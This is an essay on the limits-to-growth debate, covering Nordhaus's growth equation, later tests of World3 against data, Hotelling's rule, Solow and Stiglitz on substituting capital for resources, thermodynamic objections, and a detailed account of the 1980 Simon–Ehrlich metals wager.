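Y is output, L is labour, R is the natural resources used each year, T is land, K is capital and H is the level of technology. Each exponent is roughly the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 per cent. Suppose that land is fixed, capital grows in step with output, population grows at a rate n, and people use up a share μ of the remaining resources each year. If technology improves at a rate h, output per person grows at

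g = (h − 0.2n − 0.1μ)/0.8

Nordhaus set population growth at 1 per cent a year and resource depletion at 0.5 per cent. Crowding on the land and dwindling resources then reduce the growth of living standards by 0.25 per cent a year. Without technological progress, living standards fall by about 0.3 per cent a year for ever. With progress of 0.2 per cent a year they still fall slightly, and with 0.3 per cent they rise indefinitely. The actual rate of progress in developed countries had been between 1 and 2 per cent. Even if people used up resources ten times as fast, the reduction would be only 0.7 per cent a year.

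A tiny change in one assumption, well within the uncertainty of any forecast for a century ahead, determines whether the model predicts decline or endless growth. Nordhaus argued that the modellers could not have found this with their own tests, because they doubled resources or crop yields only once instead of including continuing progress.

His equation contains a hopeful assumption of its own, which is that labour and capital can replace resources without any fixed minimum. He accepted that things would turn out very differently if some resource were essential in the sense that each unit of output needed at least a certain amount of it. Without technological progress, output would then eventually shrink as fast as the supply of that resource. He listed three other "lethal conditions": essential farmland, a population that grows whenever incomes rise, and a pollutant that builds up to a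 catastrophic threshold. For the last of these, the highest output that the world could sustain is

Y* = αP*/ν

where P* is the dangerous amount of the pollutant, α is the share that nature removes each year, and ν is the amount emitted per unit of output. The only technology that helps is the kind that reduces ν. As an illustration, Nordhaus supposed that a doubling of carbon dioxide would be catastrophic and that emissions per unit of output could not fall. World output could then have risen only about a quarter above its level at the time. He did not claim that either supposition was realistic.

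Nordhaus concluded that critics would be wrong to rule out collapse. "A price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it," he wrote. He thought the dispute depended on measurable quantities, such as the rate of technological progress and how easily other inputs can replace scarce ones. His view was closer to the other camp's than the tone of his article suggests, since he objected mainly to the forecasters' confidence.

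### The modellers' replies

The usual reply was that the simulations were not predictions. Meadows and colleagues compared them to knowing that a ball thrown in the air will rise and then fall, without knowing how high it will go. Donella Meadows later wrote, according to EncycloReader, that the team had great confidence in its basic qualitative conclusions. This reply answers critics who treat the dates in the graphs as forecasts, but it does not answer Nordhaus, because adding technological progress to his equation changes whether the decline happens at all. Meadows and colleagues had also made a conditional forecast with a date, writing that without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest".

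The modellers had a stronger reply in their 2004 edition, which included a scenario with technological progress of 4 per cent a year. Herrington reports that growth still stops in this scenario because technology becomes increasingly expensive, but a fairly gentle decline follows instead of a collapse. Continuing progress does prevent the collapse, as the economists had argued, but the modellers could fairly say that progress has a cost, which Nordhaus's equation leaves out.

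Critics in the 1970s also found that small changes to World3's parameters could alter its results considerably. The Australian researcher Graham Turner repeated the critics' runs in 2013 and confirmed this, but the changes did not prevent overshoot and collapse.

In 2000 Jørgen Randers, one of the modellers, conceded that fossil fuels and other resources had turned out to be more plentiful than the standard run assumed. He wrote that pollution, especially by greenhouse gases, was more likely to stop growth.

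### Comparisons with later data

Turner compared three of the 1972 scenarios with world data in 2008, 2012 and 2014. Herrington reports that the standard run fitted the data much better each time than the scenario with better technology or the stabilised one. Turner left out the run with twice the resources, so his result can't show whether depletion or pollution is the greater danger.

Herrington did include it. She compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3 with data on ten variables: population, birth rate, death rate, food, industrial output, services, pollution, non-renewable resources, human welfare and the ecological footprint, a measure of people's demands on nature. One of her measures of fit was

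NRMSD = √(average of (model − data)²) / average of data

A value of 0.2 means the typical gap between model and data is 20 per cent of the average level. Her other measure used the most recent five years and compared the level of each variable and how fast it was changing. She then counted how often each scenario came closest, allowing ties.

| Scenario | Times closest to the data | Outcome in the model |
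|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 4 | Collapse through depletion |
| Twice the resources | 6 | Collapse through pollution |
| Better technology | 7 | Gradual decline |
| Stabilised world | 3 | No collapse |

For two variables, no scenario fitted well enough to count. On the first measure, every variable except pollution was within 20 per cent of the data in all four scenarios. Because the scenarios end so differently, a fit they all share can't be evidence for any one of them. Herrington notes that the two best-fitting scenarios hardly differ before 2020, and that another year or two of data could change the count.

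Her resource data could not distinguish between the two collapse scenarios, because she plotted the share of the original stock that remained, and both scenarios give the same curve on that scale. The scenarios differ only in the size of the original stock, which nobody knows. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, had also warned that the amounts of non-renewable resources and persistent pollution are hard to determine from available data. These two quantities end growth in the collapse scenarios.

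Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer to adjust the model to fit the data. They selected 35 parameters, changed them one at a time, kept whichever change most reduced the average error across eight data series, and repeated the process. The error fell by 18 per cent, from 0.332 in the standard run to 0.272. The adjusted model still collapses because of resource depletion, between 2024 and 2030.

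The improvement was uneven, with industrial output and pollution fitting better than in the standard run, but food, resources and human welfare fitting worse. Some of the new parameter values are also hard to believe. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, which would mean more workers than people of working age. A model with 35 adjustable parameters can often match eight fairly smooth curves even if its assumptions are wrong.

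Nebel and colleagues say that the timing of the peak is unreliable and that the model's relationships hold only while growth continues, because people would reorganise their economies in a collapse. They point to recent falls in indices of education and human development as possible signs of a turning point, but those falls began around the Covid-19 pandemic, and they accept that World3 cannot reproduce shocks of that kind. They also found that the standard run fits slightly better than the run with twice the resources, the opposite of Herrington's ranking. The difference in error was only 0.016, and the two studies used different measures.

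The newsletter article *Limits to Growth Update* describes another evaluation, which found that the 1972 analysis got the direction right but that change is coming later and more gradually than it projected. Economists have little reason to be persuaded by this unless somebody says how much later the decline could come before the analysis would count as wrong.

None of these studies compares World3 with a rival forecast, such as steady growth with Nordhaus's rate of technological progress. Until about 2015 both forecasts would have shown population and industry growing every year, so data up to then could hardly favour one over the other.

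Food is an exception that counts against the model. According to Nordhaus, food per person in the main scenario of the 1992 sequel peaks in 1994 and then falls by 40 per cent over three decades. No such decline occurred. Herrington's figures for recent years show that food per person in all four scenarios was moving in the opposite direction from the data, although the levels were still within about 15 per cent of the data.

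Industrial output per person should provide a better test soon. In Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios, growth stops by about 2030, and in the recalibrated model it stops no later. If output per person is still rising steadily in the mid-2030s, the two scenarios and the model will all have been wrong about the timing. If it falls, economists will want to know whether depletion or pollution was the cause, since a war or a long recession could produce a similar fall.

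## Whether capital and invention can replace natural resources

Nordhaus's equation gave a more hopeful result than World3 partly because he let labour and capital replace natural resources without requiring a fixed minimum of resources. Most of the forecasts depend on the theoretical question of whether such replacement is possible. Simon was sure that people could always replace a scarce resource. Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz, two leading theorists of economic growth, worked out in 1974 what conditions this would require. Georgescu-Roegen and Daly replied that the laws of physics make it impossible.

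### Simon's theory of resource creation

Simon set out his theory in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), whose title refers to human inventiveness. In his account, a growing or richer population wants more of some material, such as copper, which becomes scarce and rises in price. The higher price gives buyers a reason to use less of it or recycle more, and gives firms and inventors a reason to look for new deposits, better extraction methods, or substitutes. Many of these efforts fail, but some succeed, and people end up with a supply or a substitute that costs less than copper did before the shortage.

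Standard economics explains why a price stops rising once substitutes become profitable, but not why it should fall below its starting point. Simon's explanation was that the search for solutions leaves people with knowledge they keep after the shortage ends. For the price to fall that far, this knowledge has to lower costs by more than the declining quality of the remaining ore raises them. Barnett and Morse's figures suggest that it did for American minerals between 1870 and 1957, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

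Simon relied on the historical record instead. To forecast the supply of a resource, he looked as far back as the data went, asked whether there was a convincing reason to expect the future to differ, and projected the trend if he found none. The economist Groth (2007) accepts that resource shortages have not stopped growth in the past, but doubts that this settles whether growth can continue.

*The Ingenuity Gap*, a study of scarcity in poor countries, notes that the theory also depends on working institutions, especially markets. If nobody owns the fish in the open sea, a higher price gives crews a reason to catch the remaining fish sooner.

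### Hotelling's rule

In 1931, the American economist Harold Hotelling published a more exact theory of how the price of an exhaustible resource should move. Under his theory, the resource's net price must rise at the rate of interest in a competitive market (Livernois, 2009, *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*). The net price (λ) is the market price (P) minus the cost of extracting one more unit (C), so P = C + λ.

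Solow (1974) explained the reasoning in *La economía de los recursos o los recursos de la economía*, the Spanish translation of a lecture he published in the *American Economic Review*. Ore in the ground pays its owner no dividend, so the owner gains only if it becomes more valuable. Owners do better to dig up the ore, sell it and invest the proceeds if its value grows at less than the interest rate, and to wait if it grows faster.

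The Minneapolis Fed's *The Optimal Extraction of Exhaustible Resources* gives an example with no extraction costs. Oil sells for $100 a barrel, owners expect $110 next year, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Owners therefore hold oil back, which raises today's price to about $105. At that price, they gain equally from selling now and from waiting.

The rule applies to the net price, so the market price can fall for a long time if extraction becomes cheaper. Suppose a mineral sells for $100 and costs $90 to extract. The interest rate is 5 per cent, and the extraction cost falls by 2 per cent a year.

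| Year | Extraction cost | Net price | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90.0 | $10.0 | $100.0 |
| 20 | $60.1 | $26.5 | $86.6 |
| 40 | $40.1 | $70.4 | $110.5 |
| 60 | $26.8 | $186.8 | $213.6 |

The mineral is running out from the first year, and its owners know it, but its price falls for about two decades. So a falling price over ten or twenty years can't show on its own that a resource will last.

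Real prices have not followed the simple version of the rule, which assumes that extraction costs are zero or constant. Lin and Wagner (2007) report that mineral prices have mostly shown no trend, or have followed fixed trends with occasional breaks. Kronenberg (2008) considers the simplest version clearly refuted. Falling extraction costs explain part of the failure. Owners also don't know how much ore exists or what inventors will come up with, and producers sometimes act together to control the price. Solow added that nobody can trade copper for delivery in fifty years, so there is little to correct traders' guesses about the distant future.

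Owners may also expect a substitute. Nordhaus used the term "backstop technology" for a substitute that has a high but finite cost and never runs out. Solow mentioned nuclear fusion, solar power, and breeder reactors, whose uranium could last more than a million years at the 1974 rate of energy use. The cost of the backstop sets a ceiling on the price of the resource. If owners expect a cheap backstop soon, ore in the ground is worth little to them and the net price is low.

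Prices could therefore show no trend either because owners are well informed and expect no shortage or because they are short-sighted and haven't considered whether one is coming. Solow suspected that markets use resources up too fast, because people who will live in a thousand years can't bid for copper today and because he thought private investors discount the future more heavily than a society should. He also pointed out that a monopolist usually exhausts a mine more slowly than competing firms would.

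### Solow and the elasticity of substitution

Solow said he took up the subject after being "suckered into reading" *The Limits to Growth*. He wanted to know whether an economy with a finite stock of some essential resource could maintain a constant standard of living forever, even without technological progress. The answer depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to production can replace another. If the elasticity is 2, a 1 per cent rise in the price of resources relative to capital leads firms to raise their ratio of capital to resources by 2 per cent.

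Suppose that output Y depends equally on capital K and resources R. With an elasticity σ other than 1, a standard formula is

Y = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½R^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(K × R). Y, K and R all start at 1, and then the supply of resources shrinks. The table shows how much capital the economy needs to keep output at 1.

| Resources left | Capital needed, elasticity 2 | Capital needed, elasticity 1 | Capital needed, elasticity 0.5 |
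|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 4 | No amount is enough |
| 0.1 | 2.84 | 10 | No amount is enough |
| 0 | 4 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

In the last column, output can never exceed twice the amount of resources. When resources fall to 0.5, ten units of capital bring output to 0.95 and a hundred bring it to 0.995, but no amount of capital brings it back to 1. With an elasticity of 2, four units of capital can keep output at 1 with no resources at all.

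Solow concentrated on an elasticity of exactly 1. Couix (2019) explains in *Natural resources in the theory of production* that Solow found the other cases trivial. Above 1, production can continue without resources, so running out doesn't matter much. Below 1, each unit of resources can yield only a limited amount of output, so a finite stock yields a finite total and no level of consumption can last for ever.

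Even an elasticity of 1 is not enough on its own. Solow proved that, with a constant population, consumption can last for ever only if a 1 per cent increase in capital raises output by more than a 1 per cent increase in resources does. To see why, suppose that saving adds the same amount of capital in each period, so the capital stock grows to 2, 3 and 4 times its original size. If capital and resources affect output equally, the resources needed to keep output constant fall to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of the original amount. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit, so any finite stock eventually runs out. If capital has twice the effect, the resources needed fall to 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. Total use then never exceeds about 1.65 times the first period's use, so a finite stock can last for ever even though the economy never stops using it.

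Stiglitz reached a similar result for a growing population by adding technological progress. Let n be the growth rate of population, h the rate of technological progress, and β the percentage by which output rises when resources rise by 1 per cent. Consumption per person can hold steady for ever if

n < h/β

With β at 0.1 and population growing at 1 per cent a year, progress has to exceed only 0.1 per cent a year.

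Solow wrote that if substitution were very easy, "The world can, in effect, get along without natural resources." Critics often hold the quoted sentence against him, and Fix (2020) uses it to introduce a critique in *Can the World Get Along Without Natural Resources?* Solow also said that catastrophe would be unavoidable if output per unit of resources could not rise much above its level at the time. He showed, too, that substitution might be possible and still not happen, because a planner who gives less weight to later generations may choose a path on which consumption falls towards zero even when a constant living standard is possible.

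### Estimates of the elasticity

Much of the dispute between the two camps can be read as a disagreement about whether the elasticity of substitution is below 1, which fits the limits view, or at least 1, which fits the substitution view. Solow thought the little evidence available in 1974 pointed to easy substitution, but he said economists knew very little about whether the elasticity was in fact below 1.

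He and Stiglitz usually cited a 1972 estimate by Nordhaus and James Tobin, who found elasticities above 1. Stiglitz later conceded that the elasticity might not be constant, and that a pessimist could expect it to fall as resources became scarcer. He suggested testing past data for such a change. Couix replies that even a constant elasticity in the past would not show what happens when the flow of resources shrinks, since that flow has mostly grown so far.

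Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, found a much lower figure for fossil energy. In American data, the elasticity between energy and a combination of capital and labour was close to zero from one year to the next. But energy-saving technology improved faster after oil prices rose in the 1970s. The low elasticity counts against relying on capital alone to replace resources, while the faster improvement in technology supports the part of Simon's theory in which high prices lead to invention.

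In principle, economists can work out the elasticity from people's spending. Suppose that resources in the example fall to 0.5 while capital stays at 1. In competitive markets, resource owners' share of income rises from a half to two-thirds if the elasticity is 0.5, and falls to 41 per cent if it is 2. In practice, new technology also changes the shares, and its effect is hard to separate from the effect of scarcer resources.

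The elasticity of substitution also depends on what counts as a resource. Optical fibre replaces copper in a telephone network quite easily, but energy in general is much harder to replace, and nobody has a substitute for a stable climate. An economist who studies single metals and an ecologist who studies whole ecosystems could both be right about the elasticity in their own field.

### Thermodynamics and capital made from resources

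Georgescu-Roegen thought that economists should not choose the elasticity for mathematical convenience, because physics limits what it can be. In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), he started from two laws of thermodynamics, that energy never disappears and that it degrades into forms that can no longer do work. A railway engine turns the energy in coal into movement and low-temperature heat, and that heat can't run the engine again. He described the economy as a process that turns useful energy and matter into waste.

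His model for a limit to technology was the French engineer Sadi Carnot's formula for the best possible heat engine:

maximum efficiency = (T₁ − T₀)/T₁

An engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₀/T₁ of its heat into work, where T₁ is the temperature of the heat source and T₀ that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. With a source at 800 kelvin and surroundings at 300, the limit is 62.5 per cent. If existing engines reach 40 per cent, engineers can improve them for centuries and still get less than 1.6 times as much work from the same coal. Georgescu-Roegen argued that progress in general can likewise continue without passing a fixed ceiling.

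He also objected that capital is itself made from resources, so accumulating it would exhaust them. Couix shows that this argument does not work against Solow's model. New capital in the model comes out of total output, which already requires resources, and the model remains consistent because each unit of resources yields more and more output.

Georgescu-Roegen had a better argument, which was that capital and resources do different jobs. Workers and machines transform materials, while materials become the product, so extra machines can only reduce waste. A sawmill that already turns 80 per cent of each log into planks can get at most 25 per cent more planks from the same logs by installing finer saws. Daly, his former student, compared Solow's and Stiglitz's equation to a recipe in which a cook makes a cake a thousand times bigger with no extra ingredients, by stirring faster and using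 bigger bowls. He concluded that capital and nature are mainly complements, which people need together, and that capital is a poor substitute for nature.

The argument is sound for planks and cakes of a given kind, but weaker for the economy as a whole, because people can get the same service from a different product. Georgescu-Roegen replied that such substitution also has a limit, but he never derived one. Couix points out that Carnot's formula is about turning heat into work and doesn't apply directly even to pumping oil, let alone to the value of goods. Georgescu-Roegen himself observed that poisonous mushrooms contain useful energy and are worth nothing. Physics can be used to calculate the minimum energy a process needs, but not how much people will value the result.

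### The 1997 exchange

For more than twenty years, Solow and Stiglitz gave no real answer to these criticisms. After Georgescu-Roegen died in 1994, Daly edited an issue of the journal *Ecological Economics* in his memory. Costanza (1997) explains in *Answering Georgescu-Roegen* that the journal invited Solow and Stiglitz to respond because Daly's own paper was almost a direct challenge to them.

Solow replied that the second law has no immediate practical importance for modelling "a brief instant of time in a small corner of the universe". Daly answered that the law has very practical consequences. For example, nobody can burn the same lump of coal twice. Daly was right, and Solow had made a similar point in 1974, when he said that thermodynamics prevents anyone from recovering a full kilogram of recycled copper from a kilogram in use. Solow also wrote that the essential issue was substituting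 renewable resources for non-renewable ones, but his original model couldn't represent this because it contained no renewable resources.

Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, accepted that machines consist of resources but argued that they can save other resources. A more precise machine made from an abundant metal can reduce the waste of a scarce metal. His examples were the soda can, which contained far less aluminium than it had a few years earlier, and the pocket calculator, which had replaced machines weighing many pounds. He measured output by the value of the services that goods provide, so Daly's cake could become more valuable without becoming heavier.

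Stiglitz also said that the models were meant to cover the next 50 or 60 years and that nobody took their infinite horizon seriously. Several ecological economists dismissed this as an excuse. They had a point, since Solow's theorem is about what can last forever and has little bearing on a period of 60 years. Couix adds that Solow chose a constant population in 1974 because he was thinking about the long run.

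The two sides disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Stiglitz did not claim that growth could continue for ever, and he agreed that markets handle pollution badly. On the other side, the ecological economist Robert Ayres doubted that there was a fixed upper limit to the services people can get from a given material, as long as they can reuse, repair and recycle it. The open questions were how much value people can get from each tonne of material, how quickly that amount can rise, and how much of nature they should count as replaceable. The last of these depends partly on how economists measure natural capital.

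Couix concludes that neither side proved its case. But in 2009 Solow wrote that moving to a backstop based on sun, wind or biofuels was a more realistic way to think about the very long run than his own 1974 model, in which people stretch an exhaustible resource forever. Couix reads this as something like a concession to Georgescu-Roegen and Daly, although Solow did not mention them.

### Compound growth and Simon's strongest claim

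Simon did not limit his argument to sixty years. He wrote in the 1996 edition of his book that natural resources "are not finite in any meaningful economic sense", which Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2011) reproduces. In another passage, which Cafe Hayek (2018) quotes, he compared the supply of resources to the number of thoughts a person might have. According to Econlib, he also argued that the Earth's boundaries don't make resources finite because people may one day use materials from space.

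One way to test this is to use the formula for how long a stock lasts when its use grows, T = ln(1 + rs)/r. The table starts from the 23 million tonnes of copper mined in 2025 and assumes that production grows by a modest 1.8 per cent a year.

| Copper available | Years until it runs out |
|---|---|
| 5 billion tonnes (identified and undiscovered resources) | 88 |
| 300 billion tonnes (the whole resource base) | 303 |
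| 300 trillion tonnes (a thousand times the resource base) | 687 |

Copper from space would therefore delay exhaustion by less than four centuries, even if there were a thousand times as much of it as on Earth. Simon's statement is false as a claim about tonnes if copper use keeps growing forever at any fixed rate.

Simon could reply that people want the services copper provides rather than the metal itself, and that they can reuse the metal. If copper use never rises above today's level while output grows by 2 per cent a year, output per tonne of copper has to rise about sevenfold in a century, 20,000-fold in five centuries and 400-million-fold in a thousand years. This is physically possible as long as output means value, but a century or two of progress is very little evidence that it will happen.

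Simon's claim holds up much better over the next fifty years. At 1.8 per cent growth, miners would extract about 1.9 billion tonnes of copper, well under half of what geologists think exists in usable deposits. *Limits to the Growth Debate*, a mid-1970s article in *Resources*, called ultimate limits incontrovertible and imminent ones "unproven and unprovable". "Unprovable" is too strong, because people can test a forecast of an imminent limit if it has a date. But people can learn almost nothing about the next few decades from limits that are centuries away.

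### Growth with falling resource use

If Stiglitz was right that the value of output can rise without its weight rising, output should be able to grow while total resource use falls. Economists call this absolute decoupling. In relative decoupling, resource use also grows, but more slowly than output. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year reduces its total resource use only if output per tonne of resources rises by more than 3 per cent a year.

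Global material use has decoupled from economic output only in relative terms, meaning that it has grown more slowly than output but has not fallen. Annual extraction more than tripled from about 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to more than 100 billion tonnes now, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*. World output grew more than fourfold over the same period, so each unit of output now takes less material.

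Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020) reviewed 835 studies in *A Systematic Review of the Evidence on Decoupling of GDP, Resource Use and GHG Emissions* and found that relative decoupling was common for materials and carbon dioxide, while lasting absolute decoupling was rare. Some industrial countries had reduced their carbon dioxide emissions while their economies grew. The reductions were smaller when researchers included emissions from making imported goods. Including them matters because a country can cut its own emissions by buying steel abroad instead of making it.

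Carbon dioxide is the more hopeful case because solar and wind power work much like Solow's backstop. The record on materials is harder to interpret. Nearly half of the tonnage is sand, gravel and other common minerals, which are so cheap that builders have little reason to use less. Economists can therefore argue that the rising total shows only that people use more of what is abundant, while ecologists can reply that quarries, mines and farms damage the land whatever their products cost.

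## The 1980 wager between Simon and Ehrlich

Theorists could work out what it would take for people to replace natural resources, but they had no agreed way to measure whether this was happening. Simon thought prices already provided a measure. In 1980 he offered to bet on resource prices against anyone who expected resources to become scarcer, and Ehrlich accepted.

### How the bet arose

In June 1980 Simon published *Resources, Population, Environment* in *Science*, subtitled "An Oversupply of False Bad News". He claimed that the world's supply of arable land was growing, that food, energy and other resources were becoming less scarce, and that basic measures of environmental quality in the United States were improving. He also wrote that the data showed no long-run harm to living standards from population growth, and that the long-run effect should be positive if larger populations raise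 productivity.

According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking*, an article in the *Washington Post* accompanied this one, and a flurry of letters and replies followed. The tone was poor on both sides. Simon called Ehrlich and his colleagues "false prophets". Ehrlich wrote that, to a scientist, economists' ideas about limits were like the belief that Jack Frost makes the ice patterns on a window. Simon was still quoting that remark in 1996, in *Resources and Population*.

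Simon issued his challenge in the journal *Social Science Quarterly*. Ehrlich had once said that if he were a gambler, he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Simon offered to stake $10,000 on his belief that the cost of raw materials, including grain and oil, would not rise in the long run. His opponent could choose the material and any date more than a year away. The historian Paul Sabin told the American radio station WUTC (2014) that Simon's side had never received as much attention as Ehrlich's, which seems to be why Simon wanted a bet.

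Simon made one exception, for materials under government control. *Truth Serum*, an essay on Ehrlich's bets, quotes three economists who explain that Simon wanted markets without price controls, quotas or similar restrictions, because his theory was about what creative people do when markets are free.

### Why Ehrlich accepted

Ehrlich accepted the challenge with John Holdren and John Harte, both physicists at Berkeley. In their 1996 book *Betrayal of Science and Reason*, Paul and Anne Ehrlich maintain that the three men knew metals were a poor measure of the planet's condition and said so at the time. They thought the loss of soils, forests, groundwater and species mattered much more. They bet anyway because they wanted to stop Simon saying that environmental scientists wouldn't back their claims with money. They also thought they had a good chance of beating him on his own terms and that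 it would be satisfying to do so. The prices of all five metals they chose had risen between 1950 and 1975.

Simon's offer left Ehrlich better choices than metals. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) points out that much of Ehrlich's work was about food, so it isn't obvious why he bet on metals. He could have picked grain, or timber, which is renewable and was the one product in Barnett and Morse's study that had become more costly to produce. Soils, groundwater and species were harder to bet on because they have no market price.

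### The terms and the payment

The two sides drew up a contract in October 1980, using the prices of 29 September. On paper, Ehrlich's group bought $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Reason's *Betting on Humanity's Future* describes the agreement as a futures contract, in which Simon agreed to sell the group the same quantities ten years later at 1980 prices. If the metals were worth more than their inflation-adjusted 1980 prices on 29 September 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if they were worth less, Ehrlich's group would pay it.

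Simon took the larger risk. Prices cannot fall below zero, so his opponents could lose at most $1,000, corrected for inflation. If real prices had tripled, Simon would have lost twice that.

In 1990 the metals were worth $1,004, almost exactly what they had cost, according to Human Progress' *The Most Important Check in Economics*. Consumer prices had meanwhile risen by about 58 per cent, so the metals would have had to be worth about $1,580 to hold their real value. The payment was therefore

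$1,000 × 1.58 − $1,004 = $576

or, to the cent, $576.07. This is a sum in 1990 dollars. In 1980 dollars, the metals had fallen from $1,000 to about $635, or by roughly 36 per cent. Our World in Data instead describes $576 as the drop from the original $1,000, which would be a fall of 58 per cent, but its own estimates for the individual metals add up to a much smaller loss.

People also disagree about how many of the metals became cheaper. Donella Meadows (1991), who had co-written *The Limits to Growth*, wrote in a newspaper column a few months after the settlement that all five prices had fallen. The Ehrlichs counted three. Market prices from the period confirm both counts, because Meadows adjusted for inflation and the Ehrlichs did not.

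| Metal | 1980 price | 1990 price | Change before inflation | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium metal (tonne) | $7,682 | $6,575 | −14% | −46% |
| Copper (pound) | $1.01 | about $1.20 | about +20% | −24% |
| Nickel (pound) | $2.96 | $4.40–4.65 | about +50% | about −3% |
| Tin (pound) | $8.72 | $3.88 | −56% | −72% |
| Tungsten ore (10 kg of tungsten oxide) | $132–154 | $37–50 | about −70% | about −80% |

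The chromium prices and the 1980 tungsten price come from the U.S. Geological Survey's *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010* (2013). The 1990 copper price is calculated from Our World in Data's estimate of the fall in copper's real price, and the tin prices are those usually given for the wager. Because the table mixes annual averages with dealers' quotations, a payment calculated from it would be somewhat larger than the actual one.

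The price of pure chromium metal fell, but the price of ferrochromium, the alloy that steelmakers buy, rose from $972 to $1,017 per tonne of chromium. Ehrlich's group had evidently bet on the pure metal, since they paid $3.90 a pound, about nine times the price of chromium in the alloy. After inflation, both forms lost at least a third of their value.

The result for nickel was close. Its price had to reach about $4.70 a pound to keep up with inflation. The Northern Miner's *Producer Prices (September 17, 1990)* lists New York dealer prices of $5.25 to $5.45 on 30 August, and its *Producer Prices (October 15, 1990)* lists $4.40 to $4.65 on 4 October. If the bet had been settled a month earlier, nickel would probably have counted as a win for Ehrlich, though he would not have won the whole bet.

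Tin accounted for the largest share of Ehrlich's loss. In 1980, $200 bought about 23 pounds of it, which were worth $89 ten years later. They would have had to be worth $316 to keep up with inflation, so tin alone accounts for $227 of the $576. Tungsten accounts for roughly another $170. Without these two metals Simon would still have won, but by less than $200.

### Why the prices fell

Metals were unusually expensive when the bet began. World oil prices had doubled in 1979, and mining and smelting use a lot of energy. The price of chromium metal had nearly quadrupled since 1971, while consumer prices had only doubled. Sabin (2013, last chapter of *The Bet*) thinks Simon might not have won if the bet had started in another year.

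A worldwide recession then reduced demand for metals in the early 1980s, and the oil price later plunged. Neither event shows that people had overcome scarcity. A recession lowers the price of copper no matter how much is left in the ground. The fall in the oil price supports Simon a little more because, as Meadows noted, energy efficiency had improved in the meantime. High oil prices had given people a reason to save energy, which is the response his theory predicts.

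A cartel, the International Tin Council, had kept the price of tin very high. It was supposed to keep the price fair to producers and consumers, but the producers dominated it. When the price began to weaken, the council bought tin to support it, until it ran out of money in 1985. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* argues that the cartel's collapse still fits Simon's view, because he was betting that cartels break up, new producers enter the market and inventors find new methods.

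That is a reasonable defence of Simon as a forecaster, but it doesn't make tin good evidence about natural resources. If a cartel was holding up the price in 1980, the price did not measure how scarce tin was, and the fall in price did not mean that tin had become more plentiful. Simon's own rule against materials under government control should also have excluded tin. He could have objected to it but didn't, and it won him more money than any other metal.

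The tungsten price fell mainly because of China. According to the Geological Survey, Chinese exporters sold growing amounts of ore and partly processed tungsten during the 1980s, just as the recession was reducing demand. The price dropped to $28 per short ton unit (about 9 kg of tungsten oxide) in late 1986, recovered to $64 in 1988, then fell to $31 by late 1990, even though Western factories were using plenty of tungsten. The Adam Smith Institute also blames the collapse of the Soviet Union, but that happened in 1991, after the bet had ended.

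Simon expected this sort of new supply, from a country that had sold less before, but much of it came from decisions by the Chinese state and not in response to high prices. In 1991 the American government found that Chinese ore was selling in the United States for less than its fair value, and imposed a 151 per cent duty. The Chinese government restricted exports the same year, and by mid-1991 the price had more than doubled, to $67.

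Chromium fits Simon's theory better. Most of it goes into stainless steel, and strong demand for stainless steel raised chromium's price from 1987 to 1989. Meanwhile, producers had added furnaces faster than steelmakers' demand grew, and the price of ferrochromium fell from $1,609 to $1,017 in the last year of the bet. Higher demand and prices led to more supply and then to lower prices, though producers added capacity rather than inventing anything.

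Substitution also contributed to the fall in prices. Meadows noted that optical fibres, satellites and microchips replaced copper wire; aluminium and plastic packaging replaced tin; and fluorescent lights and hard ceramics replaced tungsten bulbs and tungsten steel. She also cited new ore deposits and better mining and refining. These changes all support Simon, but nobody has worked out how much of the price fall they explain. They probably matter most for copper, which lost about a quarter of its real value with no cartel or flood of exports to account for it.

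About two-thirds of the cheque therefore came from tin and tungsten, whose prices depended heavily on what governments did. The bet is much better evidence against Ehrlich's expectation than for Simon's explanation. Ehrlich thought a growing population would push prices up within ten years, but they fell while the world gained about 850 million people. This shows that recessions, cartels and trade can easily outweigh population growth over a decade. The bet can't show that the ore will last, because under Hotelling's theory the price of a mineral can fall for twenty years even when its owners know it is running out.

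### What the two sides said afterwards

Simon received the cheque in October 1990. Ehrlich enclosed no note, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' review of Sabin's book. Most people heard about the bet from Tierney (1990), a *New York Times Magazine* article of 2 December that presented the two men as the Cassandra and the Dr Pangloss of their age. The Breakthrough Institute says that Tierney cast Simon as the hero and Ehrlich as the villain. A Caltech physicist sent the article to a Los Angeles Times columnist, who recalled in *Bully for Earth* (1991) being warned that he would face "a barrel of snakes" if he wrote about it.

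Ehrlich conceded nothing in public. Meadows quotes him as saying that the bet "doesn't mean anything" and comparing Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports that all is well as he passes the tenth floor. He still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually, but called this a minor point. He worried most about the planet's declining ability to absorb the damage people do.

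The comparison explains why Ehrlich felt free to ignore the result. If a disaster gives no sign until the last moment, ten good years are no evidence against it. But in 1980, when he thought he had a good chance of winning, Ehrlich had treated metal prices as evidence.

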